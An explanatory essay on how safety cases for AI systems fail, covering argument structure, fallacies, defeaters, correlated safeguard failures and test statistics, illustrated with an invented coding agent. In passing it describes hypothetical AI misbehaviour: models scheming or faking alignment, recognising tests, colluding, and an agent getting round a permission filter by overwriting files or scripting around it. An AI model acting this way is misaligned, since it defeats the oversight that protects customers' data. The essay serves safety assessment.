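# How Safety Cases for Deployed AI Systems Go Wrong

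## What a safety case is and what counts as a wrong one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to build, license or release the system, and a reviewer inspects it before the people in charge decide. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have used safety cases for decades. For the most capable AI systems the practice is new, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about it "nascent". Their definition also requires the argument to be "defensible", so the developer should expect somebody to attack it.

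In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance once meant following set rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without ever examining the safety of its system as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Safety cases made developers responsible for that examination, and have since spread to defence, aerospace, railways, medical devices and self-driving cars. Some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

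### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case has three parts, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot write working malware, and the evidence is that it failed a set of hacking tests. The argument must justify the step from "it failed these tests" to "it cannot do this", and it is easy to leave out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues build a full case by splitting one top-level claim into narrower claims, and splitting those again, until each rests on some piece of evidence.

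Buhl and colleagues treat scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a separate component. It could equally be part of the claim, since nobody can check a claim without knowing its conditions. They also set two requirements that distinguish a safety case from a collection of test reports. The claim must be about an outcome, so "we followed best practice" does not qualify. The reader must also start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the safety case has to overturn that assumption.

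For AI, developers mainly use three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind first, and Buhl and colleagues use it in their sketch of a case for a current model, in which experts agree on capability red lines and tests show that the model stays below them. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the system has the capability but claims that monitoring, filters or limits on access will stop the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also accepts that the system has the capability but claims that it will not use it to cause the harm. As models grow more capable, inability becomes harder to argue, and developers rely more on safeguards and trustworthiness. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that nobody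 yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of these more capable systems.

AI is hard to fit into a safety case in other ways too. Lee and colleagues point out that classical engineers design to a specification and can search the design for hazards in advance. Developers train a large AI model without specifying its behaviour in that way, then find out what it can do. When a firm builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without telling anyone.

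### Who writes them now

Google DeepMind has published documents it calls safety cases. In one, it argued that its models at the time almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing their own aims. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) covers misuse and loss of control. It presents threat models alongside assessments against the company's capability thresholds, and states the key assumptions behind its judgement on loss of control.

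Anthropic's risk reports are safety cases in substance and come close to the textbook form, though the company doesn't use the name. Under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its section on misalignment (roughly, AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend) from eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, which has four sub-claims, is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often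 than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also had numbered claims. The reports are reviewed less thoroughly than safety cases in older industries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but did not request one for the August edition, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI came to the idea later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review each case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI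 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The guidelines covered training only, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, and left out both internal and external deployment.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had turned this aspiration into a process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and describes a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. After release, when the model has access to more of the world, the company expects to rely more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls.

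### The coding-agent case

A small invented case shows the possible errors more clearly than these long documents do. A company sells a coding agent, an AI model that takes a task from a customer, edits the customer's code and runs commands on the customer's machines. The company's top-level claim is that fewer than one task in 10,000 will destroy or leak customer data. It offers three pieces of evidence. The agent completed 3,000 test tasks without destroying or leaking any data. The developer trained the underlying model to refuse harmful requests. A separate program, the permission filter, checks each command and blocks any that the agent doesn't have permission to run.

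The coding-agent case cannot include an inability argument, because an agent that can repair a database can also delete it. The filter is a safeguard, and the refusal training is a reason to trust the model. The test record should show that the two work together.

The claim sets a limit per task, so if customers run a million tasks a month, the agent could lose data 99 times a month without breaking the company's promise. The company also has to argue that this is acceptable, since Buhl and colleagues require authors to justify a threshold as well as show that the system stays under it. Their own example is a much lower threshold for a far more serious harm: less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

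### False claims and unsupported claims

People call a safety case wrong for two different reasons, which they often don't distinguish. The claim may be false, for example because the agent actually loses data on one task in 2,000, or the argument may fail to support the claim. A safety case can have either fault without the other.

| | The argument supports the claim | The argument does not support the claim |
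|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Right: the agent keeps within the limit, and the company had good reason to think so | Lucky: the agent keeps within the limit, but the company had no good reason to think so |
| **The claim is false** | Misled: the company had good reason to believe the claim, and the agent exceeds the limit anyway | Wrong twice: the agent exceeds the limit, and a careful reader could have seen that the company had not ruled this out |

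The lucky company's agent loses data on one task in 50,000, well within the claimed limit of one in 10,000. The 3,000 clean test tasks do little to establish that, because an agent with twice the permitted rate, one loss in 5,000 tasks, would get through 3,000 of them without a loss about 55% of the time. No customer has lost anything, but the board that approved the agent could not have told it from a dangerous one, and the company will presumably reason the same way about its next model. A safety case has to inform a decision before anyone knows the outcome, so it needs evidence for its claim even if the claim happens to be true.

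A company can reason well from true evidence and still reach a false claim, because the evidence does not guarantee the claim. Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments for AI rely less on deduction and more on induction and statistics, so this kind of error will remain possible however careful the authors are. If the company had run 30,000 tasks without losing data, it would have had much better evidence. But an agent that loses data once in 5,000 tasks would still have had about a 1 in 400 chance of producing that record, so such evidence will occasionally mislead someone.

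Before release, reviewers can check how well a claim is supported, but they mostly find out whether it is true afterwards. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) made this distinction when they searched three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They wrote that they were judging the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. The flaws in the two cases about European air traffic are therefore not evidence that the airspace was dangerous.

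### When the rare harm happens

A harder test for the distinction: a harm occurs that the authors had rated at one in 10,000. Was the case wrong?

Whether a harm shows that the safety case was wrong depends first on how many chances the harm had to occur. An agent that loses data on one task in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one loss in its first 10,000 tasks, so a loss after months of heavy use would not be surprising. The chance of a loss within the first 100 tasks is only about 1%, so if one happens that early, the company should start to doubt its estimate of the loss rate.

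Some risk ratings can be tested only once. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster in the first year at one in 10,000, and the disaster happens. Suppose also that a reviewer had put the chance that the analysis was mistaken at one in 1,000, and thinks the true risk would be one in 100 if it was. The probability of a correct analysis followed by the disaster was about one in 10,000. The probability of a mistaken analysis followed by the disaster was 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. Bad luck is therefore the better explanation by ten to one. If the reviewer had started with a one in ten chance that the analysis was mistaken, the odds would be about eleven to one against the analysis. How much an accident counts against a claim depends on how good the argument for it was and how low the rating was. If the rating had been one in ten million, even the reviewer who started at one in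 1,000 should conclude, by a hundred to one, that the analysis was mistaken.

Greenwell and colleagues instead consider whether the case's authors had foreseen the event. If they had foreseen it and rated it as rare, its occurrence doesn't necessarily show a defect in the case. An unforeseen event always does, because the authors calculated the total risk from foreseen events alone. For example, if the agent wipes a database because the permission filter failed, the case may still be sound, provided the company had estimated how often the filter would fail. But if the agent pastes customer records into a public bug report, and nobody at the company had thought of this, the case is defective because the company's figure never included that risk.

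This rule is strict, and a case can be defective even if the people who wrote it were not negligent. One of the three cases that Greenwell and colleagues examined was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. It rested on the assumption that people in the future would disturb the site only with present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues found it difficult to imagine how anyone could avoid this assumption. Even so, the case will have been incomplete if a new technology ever breaches the store.

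The rule also works better for a case that lists hazards and adds up their probabilities than for the 3,000 test tasks, which sample the agent's behaviour without any list. Those tests could still have revealed a path to data loss that nobody had named, provided that the tasks made it possible. So the bug report shows that the company's list of hazards was incomplete, but it discredits the test record only if the tests could never have produced such a leak. Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient, is much more vulnerable, because one catastrophe by a path outside the threat model would refute it.

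### The kinds of error

Other disciplines have already named many of the ways to reach a false or unsupported claim. Logicians catalogue faults of argument, and Greenwell and colleagues turned such catalogues into a taxonomy for safety engineers. Statisticians distinguish errors of Type I, II and III. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, in their 2002 textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, sorted the ways in which a study can mislead under four kinds of validity. These names overlap. Type I and Type II describe how a decision turned out, while most of the others describe how people came to make it, so one bad case can fall under several at once. Applied to the coding agent, they are:

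- Fault of argument: the company's evidence may be accurate, but its reasoning does not get from there to the claim.
- Type I error, or false assurance: the reviewer accepts the agent as safe when it is not.
- Type II error, or false alarm: the reviewer rejects the agent as unsafe when it is safe.
- Type III error: the company proves that the agent rarely loses data, when the danger that matters is the insecure code it writes.
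- Statistical conclusion validity: whether 3,000 clean tasks support a figure of one in 10,000.
- Construct validity: whether the thing that the testers counted as a loss is the destruction or leakage named in the claim.
- Internal validity: whether the clean record came from the agent's safe behaviour, and not from a fault in the test, such as a test machine with no data on it to lose.
- External validity: whether the record holds for customers, tasks and conditions that the company did not test.

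## Faults in the argument: fallacies, defeaters and assumed independence

Even if everything the coding-agent company reports about its test tasks, refusal training and permission filter is true, it may not follow that fewer than one task in 10,000 will destroy or leak data. For instance, the fact that the developer trained the model to refuse does not establish how the model behaves.

Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in three industrial safety cases. Two of them read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which marks were fallacies. They counted 29 in the first case, 2 in the second and 14 in the third. The most common kind, with 16 of the 45, was evidence that had no bearing on the claim. The first case, for example, included four reasons to think that the design of flight crew training was valid, and three of them were only that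 somebody had specified some part of the programme.

These totals don't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. Greenwell and colleagues picked the three from eight public cases because people without expert knowledge could follow them. In the two about air traffic, they read only the argument diagrams. Still, they found 14 fallacies in the third case, whose diagrams filled just two pages.

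### What two readers found

The first case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. One reader marked 15 fallacies in it and the other marked 18, but they agreed on only 4. All 4 were instances of a single bad step that appears 15 times in the case. The first reader marked a few instances and then ignored the rest, while the second marked every one. The overlap is still small if the repeated step counts as one fault, because the first reader then found 12 faults and the second found 4, and the repeated step is the only one they both found.

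The two readers agreed more on the third case, which covered European airspace as a whole. One of its arguments was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both readers noticed that this left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

The second case, for the Swiss radioactive waste store, impressed both readers most. One of its weaknesses was that a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, but the case did not list the scenarios the panel rejected or give the reasons. The first reader also marked an argument from ignorance, but the two later agreed that the reasoning was sound, which shows that even trained readers can mistake a good argument for a fallacy.

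### The eight categories

To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues went through five general catalogues of fallacies, threw out what they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight categories:

- Circular reasoning: the author assumes the claim in order to prove it, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true.
- Diversionary arguments: irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim.
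- Fallacious appeals: the author relies on an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison.
- Mathematical fallacies: the author misuses probability or statistics.
- Unsupported assertions: the author offers no evidence.
- Anecdotal arguments: the claim holds in some circumstances, and the author doesn't show that it holds in the others.
- Omission of key evidence: the argument looks complete but lacks something it needs.
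- Linguistic fallacies: vague, ambiguous or shifting words lead the reader to a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

Most evidence about AI systems comes from tests, and five of the 33 fallacies are especially easy to commit when arguing from tests.

The first is arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The coding-agent company would commit this fallacy if it wrote "we know of no other way in which the agent could leak data" without having looked for one. If the company has looked, the same sentence can be a good argument. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of a householder who opens her garage, sees no car, and concludes that there is no car. Her conclusion is reasonable because a car in a garage is hard to miss. Leaks are much easier to miss, so the company has to describe its search in enough detail for a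 reader to judge what it would have found. Similarly, the credibility of Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient depends on how hard Anthropic looked for threats outside its threat model.

Fallacious composition, the mistake about the airspace, is inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, without considering how the parts interact. Suppose the coding-agent company tests the model alone and finds that it refuses harmful requests, then tests the filter alone and finds that it blocks forbidden commands. Neither test could reveal how the model behaves when the filter blocks one of its commands. If the filter blocks a command to delete some files, the model, which its developer trained to finish tasks, may overwrite the files with empty ones instead.

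An accurate test record can also mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. If nearly all of the 3,000 tasks were small repairs to code that never touches a database, the clean record is little evidence of how the agent will perform when a customer asks it to move a database to a new server.

Omitted evidence is harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Perhaps the company ran 5,000 tasks in all, and the agent wiped two databases during the first 2,000. The company then changed the filter and reported only the 3,000 tasks that followed. The reported figure is true, but a reader who knew about the two databases would ask whether the change had fixed the cause or only those two cases.

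Equivocation means using one word in two senses. The company's claim covers both destroying and leaking data, but its testers may have recorded a "loss" only when files disappeared. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example from a case about hacking, in which "uplift", the help that a model gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than in the claims that support it. It also describes a hypothetical circular version of the inability argument, in which the safety case cites a test as proof that a model lacks an ability, but the test's designer had assumed that AI systems lack it.

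Several computer scientists have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a program can check them. This would not have helped much with the 45 fallacies. Graydon examined the seven kinds that the two readers had found and concluded that none was strictly formal, so a program could not detect them from the form of the argument alone. In his fictional example, a program is given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and it derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A program that checks only the form of the proof cannot detect that "bank" has changed its meaning, though a person sees it at once. Graydon also surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formal safety argument, and none offered substantial evidence that formality improved anything.

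Greenwell and colleagues left "malicious" fallacies such as the straw man out of their taxonomy because they assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful attempts at deception. That assumption is reasonable in a checklist for honest engineers, but less reasonable for somebody reviewing a company that will make money if the case succeeds. Deception may not require a new kind of fallacy, since a dishonest author can omit key evidence, but it does change the reviewer's job. A reviewer can get missing test results from an honest author by asking, but has to find them independently if the author is dishonest.

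### Defeaters

A fallacy is a fault in the argument as the author wrote it. Safety engineers also use a wider term, defeater, for any doubt that, if it holds, weakens or overturns a claim, a step of the argument or a piece of evidence. A defeater can come from outside the argument, and even from something that happens after the author has finished. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what they attack:

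- A rebutting defeater denies the claim. Logs from the coding agent's first customers show 12 losses of data in 20,000 tasks, six times the limit.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The agent did complete 3,000 tasks without a loss, but on test machines where it had no permission to delete anything.
- An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. The program that recorded the results crashed during 400 of the tasks and entered them as clean.

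Each problem needs a different repair. If the logs are right, the company must improve the agent or give up the claim. If the test machines were unsuitable, the agent may still be safe, but the company needs a new test to show it. For the crashed recorder, the company may only need to rerun 400 tasks.

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sort defeaters into seven categories by where the doubt comes from. They searched twenty years of literature for safety arguments with defeaters and added some of their own. Their examples all concern small drones.

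| Category | Source of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning does not support the claim | The battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from what the authors assumed, through faults, human error, wrong settings, poor monitoring or the environment | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The data, measures or tests are unreliable or incomplete | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
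| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent with another | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structural | The design lacks a backup, or its parts depend on one another | One electrical fault disables several parts of the ground station |
| Adversarial | Somebody interferes on purpose | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete, the outcome is partly random, or nobody has thought of the risk | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

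A reviewer could use this table as a list of places to look, and then ask whether each doubt challenges the claim, the inference or the evidence. The seven categories are based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, because companies publish so few. The categories also overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. A wrongly configured permission filter with no backup would be both a contextual and a structural defeater.

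The 2025 taxonomy divides logical fallacies into failures of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, and credits this division to Greenwell and colleagues. But they took it from a textbook by T. E. Damer and then dropped it, partly because a reviewer would need to know which fallacy an argument contained before the categories could help.

Somebody has to record what becomes of a defeater after it is found. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this. Each card records what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it could arise, and how the company has responded, including any risk that remains. The form is based on 16 criteria for good documentation, drawn from 46 papers. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work."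 A card must explain how the failure would happen and what effects it would have.

Cards should be most useful for a system that keeps changing. Suppose the coding-agent company dismissed the worry that the agent would write a script to get round the filter, because the model was not good enough at writing scripts. If a card records that reason, whoever installs a better model next year can see that the worry applies again. Nobody has yet studied how well people use the cards. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out or misclassify doubts to make a case look more robust than it is. For example, they may fill the file with minor doubts that are easy to answer. In this newer work, reviewers are expected to check the authors' honesty, which the 2006 taxonomy took for granted.

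### How doubts add up

Most safety cases still contain some doubt. Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that Barrett and colleagues applied to an AI system, sets out steps for dealing with it. First, the people writing the case build an argument in which the claim at each level follows logically from the claims beneath it. Next, they and outside critics look for defeaters and try to answer them. Until someone answers a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. Finally, the writers list the small remaining doubts and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They can also calculate a probability that the top-level claim is true, but only once the logic is sound.

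Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case about hacking, in which the developer claims that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, it will detect the attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within the next five, and the company will switch the system off within one more. These add up to seven days only if no time is lost between the steps, so Barrett and colleagues have to add that as a further claim.

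Adding claims like this does not remove any doubt. Graydon makes the same point about the most common argument in safety engineering, that every hazard is under control because the search for hazards was adequate and every identified hazard is under control. Changing the first premise to "we have identified every hazard" makes the argument logically valid but moves the uncertainty into that premise. The change still helps, because a reviewer can now see the premise and challenge it.

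The fragment has seven components that could be wrong: three pieces of evidence, three claims that each piece of evidence bears on its point, and the claim that no time passes between the steps. The developer's conclusion requires all seven to be true. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of another, the probability that all seven are true is the product of their individual probabilities. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, Barrett and colleagues got 17%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. That much confidence seems hard to justify for the claim that executives will switch off a profitable product within a day.

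And this is one small fragment. A case with 100 independent components at 99.3% each would come out at about 50%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate confidence more cautiously, by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from one. Seven doubts of 0.7% each make 4.9%, which again leaves about 95%. With the illustrative values, the doubts add up to more than one, so the method gives a confidence of zero. The result is a lower limit whether or not the components are independent. The true figure equals this limit only if no two doubts can hold at the same time. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give the condition as independence.

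Both calculations give lower scores to more thorough cases. An author who states a hidden assumption adds another number below one, which lowers the total even though the case has become more transparent. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but this brings back the personal judgement that the arithmetic was supposed to limit.

In a chain like this, where every component has to hold, assuming independence usually makes the result too pessimistic. The monitoring, the revision and the shutdown might depend on the same team and budget, so that they all work or all fail. In the extreme case, if seven components are each 95% likely to hold and always hold or fail together, the whole chain is 95% likely to hold, compared with about 70% if they were independent.

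### Safeguards that fail together

Assuming that redundant safeguards fail independently makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose a coding agent will lose a customer's data only if the model goes along with a harmful command and the permission filter then lets it through. If the model and the filter each miss 1 harmful command in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000.

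The model and the filter may both miss the same danger, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a wrong setting could make a clean-up script empty the live database instead of a temporary folder. The model might classify the command as a routine clean-up, and the filter might allow it because the agent has permission to run it.

Suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from such shared causes. Then 1 harmful command in 200 gets past both of them for the same reason. Each also misses another 1 in 200 for reasons of its own, and these separate misses coincide only once in 40,000. In total, about 1 harmful command in 200 gets through, 50 times as many as the company expected. In symbols, if p is the rate at which each safeguard misses and β is the share of misses with a common cause:

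P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Even if only 1% of each safeguard's misses have a common cause (β = 1%), the rate of joint failure doubles to about 1 in 5,000. At β = 50%, a third safeguard with the same blind spot would barely lower the rate, because it would also miss the commands that exploit that blind spot. Making both safeguards ten times as reliable would lower the rate only to about 1 in 2,000 if half of their misses still had a common cause.

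Whether this breaks the company's promise depends on how often harmful commands come up. If one arises in every tenth task, independent safeguards would let the agent lose data on one task in 100,000, well within the limit of one in 10,000. With the shared blind spot, it would lose data on one task in 2,000.

To discover this, the company would have to collect the commands that the filter missed and try them on the model. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, since both would show the expected 1 miss in 100. The model should comply with about 1 in 100 of the collected commands if the safeguards are independent, but about half if half of the misses have a common cause. These rates are so far apart that even 20 commands would probably show which is closer to the truth.

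A drone in *Defeater Cards* had the same weakness. It detected other aircraft by combining their radio signals with radar and a camera, and its safety case relied on the assumption that the three kinds of sensor would make up for one another's errors. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. According to the card, the drone was late to take evasive action in two of eight test flights.

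Combining AI safety techniques gives less protection when they tend to fail under the same conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) note that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training a model to behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

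Three of the cheapest techniques turned out to share almost all of their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, one uses ratings by another AI, and in the third, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's analysis, five conditions threaten all three:

- The model's capabilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
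- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing one.
- The model carries over the wrong lesson from its safety training to new situations.

The second and third techniques could also fail if AI systems collude. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to all three techniques relying on much the same training process.

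They found a more promising pair in debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, where researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A model that pretends to share its developers' aims could defeat representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on answers being easy to judge. Both would still be vulnerable to a model that learns the wrong lesson from its safety training.

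Dung and Mai call their study exploratory. It is theoretical, with no experiments, and its table and text are inconsistent about three of the seven techniques, including representation engineering, which they describe at one point as safe from the wrong-lesson problem. Even if two techniques are both unreliable with a deceptive model, they might fail on different occasions. The study therefore gives reasons to suspect that β is large for similar kinds of training, but no value for it. It also doesn't cover monitoring, so it leaves open how independent a permission filter is of the model it checks. It does suggest that the coding-agent company shouldn't count a second round of refusal training as a second safeguard.

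### Evidence that fails together

Pieces of evidence can share a fault too. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident that the coding agent meets its limit. An agent that meets the limit always passes a particular test, and one that doesn't meet it passes one time in five. After one pass, the reviewer should be 83% confident. A pass on a second, independent test of the same quality should raise that to 96%. But if both tests use the same simulated computer, an agent that doesn't meet the limit but passed the first test might have an 80% chance of passing the second. The second pass then raises confidence only to 86%.

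Barrett and colleagues take a general rule for this from Bloomfield and Rushby. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then the second multiplies the reader's confidence by:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second result adds a lot of support for a claim when it would be surprising given the first result alone but expected if the claim is true. Repeating a similar test on the same simulator rarely produces a surprising result. The company would learn more from the logs of a few customers who agreed to a trial, because those logs can be wrong in different ways from the simulator.

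### Whether the figures are worth calculating

Many practitioners distrust numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues report interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 took a negative view of such estimates and only one a positive view. Some doubted that a body of qualitative evidence could be reduced to a single reliable number. In a separate review, Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors of methods for calculating confidence usually illustrated them with examples but did not test them, and that some methods gave implausible results. They advised against relying on figures from unvalidated methods to approve a critical system.

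Barrett and colleagues tried to make the judgements less personal by asking a panel of 50 AI "experts", all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the hacking case were to hold, and its answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise. The researchers count this consistency as a strength, but copies of one model have learned from the same data and will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate people. And unlike the forecasts, the estimates about the defeaters have no known answers to check them against.

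The better defence of the arithmetic is that it helps people compare parts of a case, even if the total means little. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values should not be given much weight. In the hacking fragment, answering the doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, and answering the doubt about the shutdown would raise it to 20%. The inputs to these figures are all invented, but a ranking can stay the same despite a good deal of error in its inputs. Even if answering the doubt about the shutdown made the evidence for it completely certain, confidence would rise only to about 22%, so the doubt about undetected attacks would still be the better one to work on.

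Asking for a number can also reveal that nobody has measured it. If a reviewer asks the coding-agent company how often its two safeguards fail on the same command, the company has to admit that it only multiplied the results of two separate tests. Even a reviewer who trusts none of the figures can see that the joint failure rate is the next thing to measure.

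## False assurance and false alarm: Type I and Type II errors

Accepting an unsafe agent is false assurance, and rejecting a safe one is a false alarm. Which is Type I and which is Type II depends on how the tester sets up the test.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default that the tester gives up only if the results would be very surprising were it true. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is keeping one that is false. The labels therefore swap when the default changes:

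| Default | False assurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "The system is unsafe" | Type I | Type II |
| "There is no hazard" | Type II | Type I |

Buhl and colleagues require the reader of a safety case to start by assuming the system is unsafe, which makes false assurance the Type I error. AI researchers often start from the opposite assumption. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) treats jailbreak detection as a test with "legitimate input" as the null hypothesis, so missing a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its safeguards, is a Type II error. A reader used to that convention would misread a 5% Type I error rate claimed in a safety case, so the terms "false assurance" and "false alarm" are clearer.

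The default also determines who gains from a weak test. Testers usually fix the Type I error rate in advance, often at 5%, and the Type II rate then depends largely on how much data they collect. If the default is "no hazard", a company that runs a small test will probably find no significant harm, whether or not there is any. If the default is "unsafe", a small test will probably fail to clear the product, so the company has a reason to run a bigger one.

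European pesticide regulators have had this problem with honeybees. Field studies tested for a significant difference between treated and untreated colonies, but they were often too small to detect a harmful one. Under the revised guidance, the null hypothesis is that the pesticide does unacceptable harm, for instance by shrinking colonies by 10% or more, and the study has to reject it. *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024) notes that this moves the burden of proof, and calls the change reasonable where earlier studies have found an adverse effect.

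*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the burden of proof on developers. A safety case should state explicitly who bears that burden and how often the reviewer is willing to accept an unsafe system by mistake. A statement such as "We found no significant harm" doesn't make either clear.

### What 3,000 clean tasks support

The coding-agent company has to show that its data support the figure of one in 10,000, which is a question of statistical conclusion validity. Doctors use a shortcut called the "rule of three" for records with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If none of n patients has the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

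The rule follows from the chance of seeing no losses in n tasks. If each task has probability p of a loss, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any loss rate above 3/n would produce no losses less than 5% of the time.

For 3,000 clean tasks, the limit is one in 1,000, ten times the rate the company claims. The company needs about 30,000 clean tasks to support its claim of one in 10,000.

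Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask for two judgements from an assurance case: how safe the system is, and how confident people can be in that assessment. They take 95% confidence to mean expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. The coding-agent company gave only the first judgement. Its 3,000 tasks support a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but a rate below one in 10,000 with only 26% confidence. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer can choose between a stronger claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more.

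Running 30,000 tasks would protect customers from false assurance, but it could be unfair to the company. The table compares four tests, each of which allows a maximum number of losses, for an agent exactly at the limit and one five times safer.

| Tasks run | Losses allowed | Chance of accepting an agent that loses data once in 10,000 tasks | Chance of rejecting an agent that loses data once in 50,000 tasks |
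|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 91,500 | 4 | 5% | 4% |

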